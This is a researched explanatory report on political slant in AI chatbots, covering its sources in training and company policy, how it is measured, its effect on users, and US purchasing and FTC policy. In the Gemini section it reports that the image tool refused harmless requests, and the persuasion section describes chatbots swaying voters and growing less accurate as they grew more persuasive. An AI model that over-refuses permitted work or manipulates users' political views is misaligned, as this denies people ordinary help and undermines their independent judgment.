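# Political bias in AI chatbots, and whether markets or government should correct it

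## What is the dispute about, and why do chatbots have political leanings?

An AI chatbot has a political slant if its answers consistently favour one side of contested political questions. Many studies have found that popular chatbots such as ChatGPT lean left of centre. Surveys put the share of US adults who have used AI for election information anywhere from 8% to 40%, depending on how the pollster asks, according to the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). The dispute is about who, if anyone, should correct the slant.

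One camp wants government to correct political bias in chatbots. President Trump's 2025 executive order asks that the AI models federal agencies buy meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", as Axios reported in *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI*.

Others would leave the matter to competing companies and their users, reasoning that a user who dislikes one chatbot can switch to another. *Google's Gemini AI Fiasco*, an opinion piece from the conservative Steamboat Institute, harshly criticizes Google's politics but argues that government should not punish the company, which it says answers only to its shareholders and consumers.

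The last camp denies that any model can be neutral. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues argue in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) that real neutrality is impossible, because treating every opinion equally would mean including defences of Nazism. They ask companies to document their training data so that outsiders can trace a slant to its source. Researchers in a related field, pluralistic alignment, try to build systems that serve people with differing values without imposing one set.

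Whether markets or government should correct the slant depends a good deal on where it comes from. If a company's staff add it on purpose, customers or officials can press them to stop. If the chatbot picks it up from internet text during training, nobody chose it, and it is much harder to say exactly what should be fixed.

### How training can introduce a slant

Chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), which developers build in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text. The resulting base model can continue a document but is bad at answering questions. If the training text contains more of one political opinion than another, the model is more likely to continue a document with the more common opinion.

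Post-training turns the base model into a chatbot. Developers first train it on example answers, a step known as supervised fine-tuning. Then raters, typically crowdworkers, compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Because people can read only so many answers, companies train a second model on the raters' choices, as *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. This "reward model" scores new answers, and developers adjust the chatbot until its answers score well. A slant can enter through the examples, the instructions given to raters, the raters' tastes or the reward model.

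Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the formula that this last step approximates. For a question x and an answer y:

p_tuned(y | x) = p_base(y | x) × exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z

Here r is the reward, β sets how hard training pushes towards it, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the base model is equally likely to give either of two answers, and the reward model scores one of them a point higher. With β at 1, the tuned model will give that answer about 2.7 times as often as the other. The base model's leaning stays in the equation because the reward only multiplies it.

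After training, a company can also steer its chatbot through the system prompt, the standing instructions that the chatbot gets before any user writes to it. The company can change these in minutes, without retraining the model. Stored information about the user can also tilt answers. The Algorithms+Elections Project had 160 ChatGPT users ask election questions just before the 2026 midterms, with the memory feature on and off. In the preliminary results, memory moved the answers slightly towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations.

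### Training text

*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) reports the classic experiment. Feng, Park and colleagues further trained two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left, centre and right-wing text from news sites and Reddit. They then gave the models the Political Compass test, which uses 62 statements to produce social and economic scores between −10 and 10. The scores generally moved left after training on left-wing text and right after training on right-wing text. Most shifts were small, but training on left-leaning Reddit forums moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03.

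So partisan text can cause a slant, but it is harder to establish whether a chatbot's ordinary training data does. Ceron and colleagues studied this using open models, whose makers publish their training data. They sampled six datasets behind three model families and sorted the documents into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral. Only about 5% of pretraining documents and 2.5% of post-training documents were political, but left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by at least 1.7 to 1. The ratio was highest, at 6.3 to 1, in the example answers used to post-train a model called OLMo 3.

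They also compared the positions in the data with the positions in the models' answers on eight policy issues and found an average correlation of 0.88. LLMs did the sorting, which might make a reader doubt the result, but a separate count of news articles by the known leaning of their outlets pointed the same way. The correlation covers only eight issues and, as the researchers stress, does not prove causation.

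OLMo 3's base model already leaned in the same directions as the finished chatbot. That fits poorly with *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026), which attributes bias to post-training. However, that paper studied bias between countries rather than parties. Bladon and Bent tested seven small open models before and after post-training, giving them short scenarios (such as one country shooting down another's military aircraft) and asking which side had acted more justifiably. Six of the seven base models were close to neutral. After post-training, six of the seven had shifted in the direction their maker's home country would suggest. Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, went from no measurable preference to odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour.

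Six out of seven is limited support for a general rule about makers, but the jump in Qwen is hard to explain away. The base models are the weak point because, as Bladon and Bent concede, they may have leanings that a forced choice does not reveal. Rozado (2024) had the same problem in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*. The base models he tested showed no clear lean, but they often answered incoherently.

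The two results may conflict less than they seem to. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) tracked OLMo 3 through its training and measured many kinds of bias, not only political. The measured share of bias was 17.8% in the base model, 35.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 51.5% at the end of training. More than half of the base model's bias was what the paper classes as deep, and later training barely changed that part. In this one model, at least, pretraining produced some bias and every later stage added more.

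### Human raters, and the reward for truth

Suspicion of the raters goes back to Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023). *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* put 1,498 questions from Pew opinion polls to nine models and compared the answers with those of 60 groups of Americans, on a scale where 1 means a perfect match. OpenAI's base model davinci matched liberals (0.774) and conservatives (0.773) almost equally well. The later text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned on human feedback, matched both groups less closely, with a larger drop for conservatives (to 0.683) than for liberals (to 0.721).

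The tuned OpenAI models best matched the views of liberal, educated, well-off people, which roughly fits what OpenAI had published about an earlier group of its raters. Santurkar and colleagues warn in a footnote that they cannot link the models' leanings to the raters, because OpenAI does not disclose who rates for its commercial products. A feedback-tuned model from another company, AI21 Labs, kept roughly the same profile as the base models, so human feedback does not always push a model towards liberal views.

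Raters' politics can pass into a model. In *Hope vs. Hate* (2025), researchers fine-tuned models on Republican, Democratic or independent raters' judgments of comments on LGBTQ+ news, and each model picked up some of its raters' outlook. Those models label content rather than chat, however. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) calls it plausible and testable that raters' working conditions also distort their choices. Raters' influence on the political leanings of the big commercial chatbots is still only inferred.

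Evidence also suggests that a slant can appear without opinionated raters. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models only to tell true statements from false ones, using material such as everyday facts and science questions. They removed the little political content they found, then had the models score 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on matching topics. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of 12 cases, and larger models usually showed a bigger gap.

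One explanation for chatbots' left-leaning answers is that the facts favour the left. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, takes this view in a letter accusing Republicans of mistaking "fact-based outcomes" for bias. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, goes further, arguing that any model trained to be harmless and honest must lean left because harm avoidance and respect for scientific consensus are closer to progressive values.

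The results by topic don't fit this explanation well. The truth-trained models leaned left most strongly on labour unions, which are hardly a matter of settled fact, and they leaned right on taxes and the death penalty. Climate change, the standard example of a fact that one party resists, did not stand out. Hagendorff's argument about harmlessness may still hold, but this experiment does not test it.

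Fulay and colleagues did not determine why their truth-trained reward models had a political lean. A 2026 study by Christian and colleagues suggests that reward models may inherit values from pretraining. They trained reward models on identical rating data but started from different base models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, and the differences between the base models persisted. In an earlier comparison, reward models scored one-word answers to what is "the greatest thing ever", and the Llama-based one ranked "Freedom" highest while the Gemma-based one ranked "Love" highest. Neither word is left or right, but if reward models inherit values from pretraining, the truth-trained ones could have inherited a political lean too. They were built on a model family called Pythia, and Ceron and colleagues counted about two and a half left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in a version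 of Pythia's training text. Neither paper tests whether the training text caused the reward models' lean.

### Company policy and the Gemini images

A company can give a model a political slant. Rozado fine-tuned a version of GPT-3.5 on about 34,000 snippets of left-leaning text, and it moved left on political tests. Fine-tuning on a similar set of right-leaning text moved it right. However, *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that fine-tuning changed test scores but the political content of the fine-tuning data made no difference. The results may differ because Rozado's data included ready-made answers to political questions, which is close to coaching the model for the test.

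A company's ability to shape its chatbot's politics is not evidence that it did so, and Rozado cautions against reading his results as proof that companies inject politics on purpose. Companies more rarely state political aims for their models openly, and when they do, the aim is to move away from the left. Meta said in 2025, in a passage that Hagendorff quotes, that leading models "historically have leaned left" and that it aimed to remove bias from its own. *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), from Chalmers University of Technology, describes a study in which five of six models landed near the middle of Swedish politics. A researcher connected the exception, Grok, with its owner Elon Musk's stated aims.

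The best-known case of slant from company policy is the image generator that Google added to its Gemini chatbot in February 2024. Users who asked for an American Founding Father got Black, Latino and Native American men, as O'Brien and Swenson recall in *Trump's 'AI Action Plan' to mix tech industry wishlist with culture war* (2025). Gizmodo (2024) reported that the generator also produced Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and apparently refused to draw white people at all.

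Google paused images of people about three weeks after the launch, and a senior vice president, Prabhakar Raghavan, explained the failure in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned the system to show a range of people. It reasoned that its users live all over the world and that a request for football players should not return a single ethnicity. But the tuning made no exception for requests where a range made no sense, such as historical scenes. The model also became far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. Raghavan denied that Google had wanted to exclude any group, and promised extensive testing before the feature returned. O'Brien and Swenson write that Google quickly fixed the tool.

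The post refers to "tuning" but not to a hidden instruction, so an outsider cannot tell from it whether the push for variety came from training or from words that Google's software silently added to each request. Either way, the episode is the clearest link on record between a company's choice and a politically charged result. But it involved an image generator, so it cannot explain why a chatbot's written answers favour labour unions.

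### The charge of "AI censorship"

Two technology investors used the Gemini affair to make a larger argument about AI censorship. In June 2023, before Gemini produced its pictures, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, warned that even moderating "egregiously terrible" content would lead to demands for more censorship (Gordon, 2023). In December 2024 he cited the pictures as an example, telling an interviewer that AI had been a "censorship machine" from the beginning and that "it's 100% intentional. That's how you get black George Washington at Google" (UnHerd, 2024). He considers AI censorship far more dangerous than censorship on social media because he expects AI to become the "control layer" for schools, health care and government.

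David Sacks, who became President Trump's AI and crypto adviser and has since left the post, complained in 2024 that the AI was "so programmed with diversity and inclusion" that it could not answer accurately. He later decided that "woke AI" was too mild a term. He prefers "Orwellian AI", which he defined as "AI that lies to you, that distorts an answer, that rewrites history", according to DeSoto's *Trump Tech Czar Says AI's Danger More Like Orwell's '1984' Than 'Terminator'*.

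Andreessen is right that people inside Google chose a policy and built it into the product, but his phrase "100% intentional" goes further than that. Google meant to vary the people in generic pictures, but by its own account did not mean to produce a Black George Washington. Sacks also blames the government. Benzinga reports that he traced the images to President Biden's executive order on AI, which he said promoted diversity values in models. Raghavan cited only Google's worldwide customers in his explanation, not the order, so the government's role is Sacks's inference.

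Both men also oppose much AI regulation. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) noted Andreessen's "libertarian-ish aversion" to it. Sacks calls himself a techno-realist, but Fox Business' *White House AI czar blasts blue states for inserting 'woke ideology'* reported that he attacked Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination as unnecessary. In remarks published by the conservative campaign group MRC Free Speech America (2025), he said of such state laws that "this type of ideological meddling" had produced the Black George Washington. Sacks therefore sees striking down rules and fighting censorship as largely the same job. The 2025 executive order is the awkward exception, since it has government define neutrality for the models it buys. Gizmodo noticed an apparent reference to Gemini's pictures in the order's text.

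## Do chatbots lean left, and does it change what users think?

Researchers first tested chatbots for political bias by giving them the online quizzes that show people where they stand politically. In the winter of 2023–24 Rozado, an associate professor at Otago Polytechnic in New Zealand, gave 24 chatbots 11 of these tests, ten times each. On ten of the tests, most of the chatbots scored left of centre. On the Political Compass, they averaged −3.7 out of a possible −10 on economic questions and −4.2 on social ones. The exception was the Nolan Test, which rated most of them as centrist. Rozado took this as a reason to examine the tests more closely.

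His base models showed no clear lean on the quizzes, and he does not treat the chatbots' lean as proof of deliberate slanting.

### The trouble with quizzes

Real users rarely force a chatbot to agree or disagree with a statement. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found 12 earlier papers that had tested language models with the Political Compass, 10 of which forced the model to pick one of the test's four options. When Röttger and colleagues removed that requirement, the four OpenAI models they tested gave only one usable answer in total. In a sample of unusable answers from all ten models in the study, most included a line like "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions", and 63% gave arguments for both sides. The test has no neutral option, so a balanced answer counts as a failure.

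Small changes in wording also shifted the scores. GPT-3.5 scored (−1.5, −1.9) when asked how it "perceives" the statement and (−3.2, −4.4) when asked to "state" its opinion. That gap is larger than the one between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test in 2020.

The researchers then asked two models to write freely, for instance in a blog post, while still taking a clear stance. On about a third of the statements, the models switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing. Around two-thirds of the switches on economic questions were to the right, so the quiz format may have exaggerated the economic lean. But the models never switched from disagreeing to agreeing, so their quiz answers seem to reflect, at least partly, a tendency to agree with multiple-choice statements.

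Rozado concedes the point about forced choice but rejects the "spinning arrow" description. He had randomly varied the wording around each question, and a model's scores typically varied by only about 8% between retakes. He argues that the results aren't arbitrary, because they lean the same way across retakes, models and tests. He is right about the direction, since both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart even in the rewording experiment. But how far left they sat depended heavily on the phrasing, so quizzes are a poor basis for ranking chatbots or tracking small changes over time.

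*Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, from the think tank Brookings, used quizzes on seven chatbots and concluded that, apart from Grok, they had not changed much in response to the new politics in Washington. A quiz could easily miss a modest change, however. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) used the Wahl-O-Mat, a German questionnaire that matches voters with parties, and found that larger models leaned further left and that the lean shifted with the language of the questions.

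*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that "bias" is not well defined because it means a departure from political neutrality, which is not well defined either. Political scientists usually describe the pattern of positions someone takes without calling it biased. The objection to the word is fair, but the pattern in chatbots' answers exists whatever we call it.

### Longer answers

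Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, tried to get round the quiz problem by combining four measures:

- He compared the models' writing with speeches in Congress, using 1,000 two-word phrases typical of each party, such as "gun violence" for Democrats and "southern border" for Republicans.
- He had software sort the models' policy recommendations into left, centre and right.
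- He scored the tone of their writing about 290 public figures.
- He gave them three of the old quizzes.

Every ordinary chatbot scored left of centre. The base models did too on the first three measures, though more mildly, which suggests the quizzes had missed something. The phrase count is the weakest measure because, as Rozado admits, Democratic phrases may simply be more common in everyday English. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, published the full report, which argues that the lean is not inevitable because fairly cheap retraining can shift it.

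The result also holds outside the United States, though less clearly on some measures. In *An Analysis of AI Political Preferences from a European Perspective*, Rozado reports that over 80% of the chatbots' policy recommendations for the EU and the UK leaned left. On housing, most chatbots favoured terms like "rent control" and "social housing". On a scale from −1 to 1, their tone averaged +0.71 towards left-wing parties and +0.15 towards right-wing parties, but it was nearly the same for left-wing and right-wing national leaders (+0.48 and +0.36). A reader suggested under the post that asking for policy recommendations biases the test, because people who want government to do less write fewer of them. That might explain part of the 80%, but not the difference in tone between parties.

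*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test of political bias in what chatbots write for users. The researchers took 212 political issues and 3,916 ways of asking for a piece of writing, spelling mistakes included, from real conversations between users and chatbots. They combined these into 2.49 million prompts and ran a sample of 636,000 on eight models from late 2024. They counted a model as having a default stance on an issue if at least half of its answers took the same position, whether for, against or neutral. Every model had a default stance on at least 70% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini was reliably neutral on the ethics of abortion, but wrote in favour of gender-inclusive language and cutting carbon emissions, on which Americans are also divided.

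To see whether these stances matched a party's, the researchers compared the models with Democratic and Republican voters on 20 issues, using voters' answers from the website iSideWith. They scored both voters and models by subtracting the share against from the share in favour. The models were closer to Democrats on 17 of the 20 issues. Their average distance was about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans. The models opposed the death penalty more strongly than Democrats did, scoring around −0.5, while Democrats split almost evenly (−0.04). The voters were volunteers and 20 issues may not represent American politics, but the choice of issues alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

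Users could usually override the model's default stance. GPT-4o-mini reliably produced a positive text on request for 79% of issues and a negative one for 93%. It produced criticism less reliably on issues it favoured by default.

All this work uses language models to grade the answers, because 636,000 texts are too many for people to read. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found that models often label neutral news articles as left-leaning. A grader with that bias would make chatbots look more left-wing than they are. *IssueBench* is less vulnerable to this error than Rozado's sorting of policy proposals, because its grader only had to decide whether a text was for or against something. In a check against 500 answers that people had labelled, the grader almost never confused the two.

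### What readers see

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. They then asked 10,007 Americans to judge the answers, collecting 180,126 judgments.

For example, suppose 100 people read an answer, and 55 call it slanted to the left, 20 call it slanted to the right and 25 see no slant. If left counts as −1, right as +1 and no slant as 0, the average score is (20 − 55)/100 = −0.35.

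This score measures perceived slant, not accuracy, since nobody in the example checked the facts. An accurate answer could score −0.35 if enough conservatives found it left-wing, while a false answer could score 0 because no reader saw a slant in it. An answer would also score 0 if half the readers found it left-wing and half found it right-wing.

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger slant and saw it in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats saw it in those of seven. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, and Elon Musk's xAI came second. Google's and DeepSeek's models were on average indistinguishable from neutral.

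Hall's team repeated the exercise with models released by late summer 2025. This time people rated Grok, xAI's chatbot, as the most left-wing, and Gemini was the only major model without a noticeable lean, as Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture*. Even Democrats saw a left-wing slant in three of the five models. (Hall discloses that he is a paid adviser to Meta and a16z crypto on unrelated matters.)

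The researchers don't think readers are mistaking plain facts for left-wing opinion, because they chose questions whose answers depend on values and because Democrats often agreed with Republicans about the slant. One answer, from an Alibaba model, called for abolishing the death penalty without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. A reader could find that answer one-sided without disputing any fact in it.

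The team also told the models to be neutral. Readers found the new answers less slanted and better, and said they trusted them more. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that perceived slant changed most among Republicans, who also became modestly more interested in using the models. In the later round, Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers without a slant.

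Neutral answers can still be bad. In February 2024, a user asked Gemini whether Elon Musk's tweets or Hitler had done more harm to society, and Gemini left that judgment to the individual. Hall cites this as a case where neutrality went wrong, and told Harrison that neutrality is "not a panacea".

People who prefer unslanted answers in a survey may still choose a slanted chatbot. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (2026), researchers built chatbots with a left or right lean, and most participants recognised which was which. The left-leaning bot was chosen by 88.8% of liberals and three-quarters of moderates, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

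### The Washington Post test

The Washington Post asked six chatbots political questions and recorded whether each answer gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. It published the results on June 24, 2026, in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased? We tested them*.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 70%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43%, Grok 4.3 in 40% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 7%. Gemini gave both sides in the rest of its answers. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other chatbot, including one on trans rights that matched Musk's public position, but it still gave more left-leaning answers than right-leaning ones.

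The 80% figure does not describe normal use well. The Post had instructed the chatbots to write no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade reading level. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a replication that closely matched the Post's results with those instructions, then removed them in steps. The table gives the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments.

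| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Replication, no word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Replication, none of the Post's instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| The same, without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

One "fringe" question was whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. The Post counted "yes" as the right-wing answer, though most Republicans would probably disagree. The author kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats backed the left-wing answer and at least 30% of Republicans backed the right-wing one.

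However, a reader of the post objected that a chatbot could mention both sides every time and still always recommend the left-wing policy. The author's stricter scoring, which considered framing, weight of evidence and final recommendation, partly supports this objection. By that measure, 67.4% of GPT-5.5's answers were at least somewhat left of centre, though only 10.5% were solidly left-wing. For Claude, 81% of answers favoured neither side.

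Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic did this grading. The author checked samples by hand, and the OpenAI grader agreed with 178 of the Post's 180 labels. But those labels only cover which arguments an answer contains. Judging its overall leaning is harder, and Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found that language models are poor at predicting whether people will see a slant. The 67.4% is therefore less reliable than the figures in the table.

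GPT-5.5 had a real but mostly mild lean, and the word limit made it look extreme. People do sometimes ask for one-line answers, though, and those may be closer to what the Post found. The rankings of the chatbots are less reliable than the general direction of their lean. Hall's raters saw DeepSeek as neutral in spring 2025, but it ranked second for slant a year later in the Post's test, which used a different DeepSeek model and a different method. Gemini ranked as the least slanted in both.

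### Does the lean rub off on users?

Much of the evidence on whether chatbots change minds comes from studies in which researchers instructed them to persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, one of two large studies published in December 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults talk with 19 models about 707 political issues. The most persuasive set-up moved opinion by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

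In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin and colleagues found that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris before the 2024 US presidential vote moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. One arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the effects on voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate were around 10 points.

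These numbers show what a campaign could do with a chatbot. They are much weaker evidence of what happens when someone asks ChatGPT to explain rent control. In that case the chatbot may lean to one side, but it isn't set up to persuade the user and may well mention the other side.

A 2025 experiment by Jillian Fisher and colleagues at the University of Washington comes closer to that situation. They had 299 Democrats and Republicans make political decisions with help from an ordinary, a liberal or a conservative version of ChatGPT. Members of both parties who used a slanted version were more likely to move towards its side than those who used the ordinary one. The researchers hadn't told the chatbots to persuade anyone, but they had secretly told the slanted ones to answer as radical partisans, a much stronger lean than any mainstream chatbot has shown in tests. They measured opinions only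 during the session, so the experiment can't show whether the change lasted.

In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter and colleagues (2024) tested whether the existing lean of commercial models affects voters. They asked 935 registered US voters to discuss the presidential candidates with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4 over five exchanges, without telling the models to support anyone. The Democratic nominee's lead among these voters grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. This is the most direct evidence that a model's existing lean can influence voters. However, each voter had one short conversation, the models are now several generations old, and a chat about the candidates is more likely to affect a vote than an occasional political question is.

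Warning users about a chatbot's political slant makes it less persuasive, but it still influences them. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment on economic policy questions with 2,144 people, conducted between December 2025 and January 2026. Some participants first read a warning that the chatbot's training data favoured the other party's views. The warning cut the chatbot's persuasive effect by 28%.

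## What has the US government done, and does the First Amendment allow it?

The Trump administration gives two reasons for acting against slanted chatbots. It does not want to spend taxpayers' money on them, and it thinks companies that hide a slant deceive their customers. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order President Trump signed in July 2025, makes the first argument. According to the order, Americans will increasingly learn and get information through AI, and "ideological biases or social agendas" built into a model can distort its answers, so the government has a duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an agenda.

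The argument about customers comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) objects to other parts of the FTC's plan but accepts part of this argument, agreeing that people who rely on AI for important decisions "deserve to know" if its makers designed it to pursue unexpected goals.

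### The executive order

Executive Order 14319 requires federal agencies to buy only LLMs that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully and admitting uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means not manipulating answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers also may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

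That exception lets companies comply without changing the model if they are open about its ideological judgments, for instance by disclosing the system prompt. The order is less clear about unintended slant. Its ban on building in partisan judgments covers only intentional ones, but a strict official could read the phrase "neutral, nonpartisan tools" as ruling out any slant, including one that comes from the training text.

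The White House budget director, Russell Vought, explained how to apply the order in a December 2025 memo known as M-26-04. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to request at least four things from anyone selling them an LLM:

- a policy on acceptable uses
- a summary of the model, typically covering its training, risks and test scores
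- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

If agencies need more information, they can ask for things such as system prompts, details of content filters and the vendor's own tests for political bias. They can also ask what the vendor changed to comply with the rules of any government other than the federal one, which would include the European Union and Colorado.

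Vought gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. He exempted national security systems but encouraged agencies to apply the principles there too. The memo also does not cover AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own paperwork. For models under free open-source licences, Vought asked agencies only to do some checking before use. The memo expires after two years unless the budget office extends it. A vendor that breaks the terms and won't fix the problem can lose the contract and, under the order, must pay the cost of removing the model.

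The memo sets no threshold for neutrality and leaves each agency to judge from the vendor's documents. Companies therefore avoid a federal test of political opinions, but they don't know what will satisfy a particular official.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, tried to write the principles into its contracts but later dropped most of the neutrality language. Its first draft would have let the government test models for bias without revealing how, and end the contract of any company that failed to meet the principles, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* (2026). The law firm Venable (2026) noted that in June 2026 GSA deleted a reference to DEI but still demanded a "neutral, nonpartisan tool". Technology companies kept objecting. Will (2026), in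 *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, lists Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the critics of the draft, and the "unbiased AI principles" among their complaints.

GSA's final clause took effect on October 19. It requires vendors to use "reasonable efforts" to make their models accurate and objective on factual questions, and drops the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). But the government can still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and stop using it at any time. Vendors have seven days to report any change that materially increases bias.

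The wording may change again because a formal rulemaking must follow, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, from the law firm Wiley. For now, GSA's clause requires less than the president's order, which still calls for both principles in every new federal LLM contract.

### The FTC's proposal

The executive order itself says that government should be "hesitant to regulate" how AI models work in the private market. A year later, the FTC proposed something close to such regulation. Its commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comments on the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which they released on July 1. President Trump had ordered such a statement the previous December. The comment period closed on July 31, and as of early December the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version.

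Under Section 5 of the FTC Act, a company deceives its customers if something it says, does or leaves out is likely to mislead a reasonable person about a point that affects their choices. The FTC argues that AI companies present their products as tools that aim to give the best possible answer, and that users believe them. In its view, a company that secretly steers its model towards some other goal therefore misleads its users, whatever its motive. One of the FTC's examples is a developer who trains a model to correct supposed "historical injustices" in the facts. The company can avoid liability by disclosing the goal, and the more surprising the goal would be to users, the more prominent the disclosure has to be.

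This goes beyond the FTC's earlier work on AI, which mostly concerned exaggerated claims about what a product could do, as Inside Privacy's *FTC seeks comment on proposed policy statement addressing AI accuracy* points out. For example, the FTC acted against DoNotPay for claiming that its chatbot could replace a lawyer.

The proposal also targets state laws. The FTC (2026) accused Colorado in its announcement of appearing to "coerce companies" into altering their models' output to suit the state's ideology, and argued that federal law overrides such a law where the two conflict. Rozen and Godoy (2026) report in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* that companies that train chatbots to avoid discriminatory answers could therefore be breaking federal law. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) reply in a joint comment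 that a policy statement lacks the force of law, so it cannot cancel a state's rules. The FTC would have to bring a case and persuade a court.

It would also need better evidence of what users expect. The draft asserts that over 90% of the time, people accept chatbots' answers without checking them. *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026), a response from a libertarian-leaning think tank, traces that figure to an Anthropic report in which 8.7% of users checked facts. The other users may have trusted Claude to be neutral, but they may also have been busy or not cared much about the answer. The FTC cites no survey that asked users why they didn't check.

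### Government as buyer

The First Amendment restricts government much less when it buys a product than when it regulates one. An agency buying a chatbot to answer tax questions can ask for one that doesn't volunteer opinions on abortion, much as it could ask the same of a firm writing its leaflets. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and its partners want the FTC's proposal withdrawn, but they concede that the executive order "may well be permissible" for models the government buys.

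The government's freedom as a buyer has limits. In a 2013 case about funding to fight AIDS, the Supreme Court held that government can set conditions on the programmes it pays for but cannot use the money to control what the recipient says elsewhere. A rule about the chatbot that agencies use is therefore easier to defend under the First Amendment than one that makes a company change the chatbot everyone else uses. In practice the two may be hard to separate, because a company might find it cheaper to change one model for all its customers than to maintain a separate version for the government.

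Government also cannot use a purchasing decision to punish a company for its opinions. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" (Reason, *Judge Rejects 'Orwellian Notion' That Anthropic Is a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026), and the Pentagon designated it a security risk. According to Lawfare's summary, the government argued that hidden guardrails reflecting the company's private morality could endanger troops and civilians.

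Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. She did not believe the government's security argument, partly because the defence secretary had proposed days earlier to use a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal and that a related case was pending in another court. The dispute was about military uses of Claude, not its political answers, but the same reasoning would protect a company that publicly defended a chatbot officials considered woke.

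### Government as regulator

The FTC's proposal is much harder to defend under *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about Texas and Florida laws that limited how social media companies could moderate posts. Texas defended its law as correcting a bias against conservatives. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts for more analysis, but said that choosing and arranging other people's posts is expression, and that it is "no job for government" to "un-bias" that expression.

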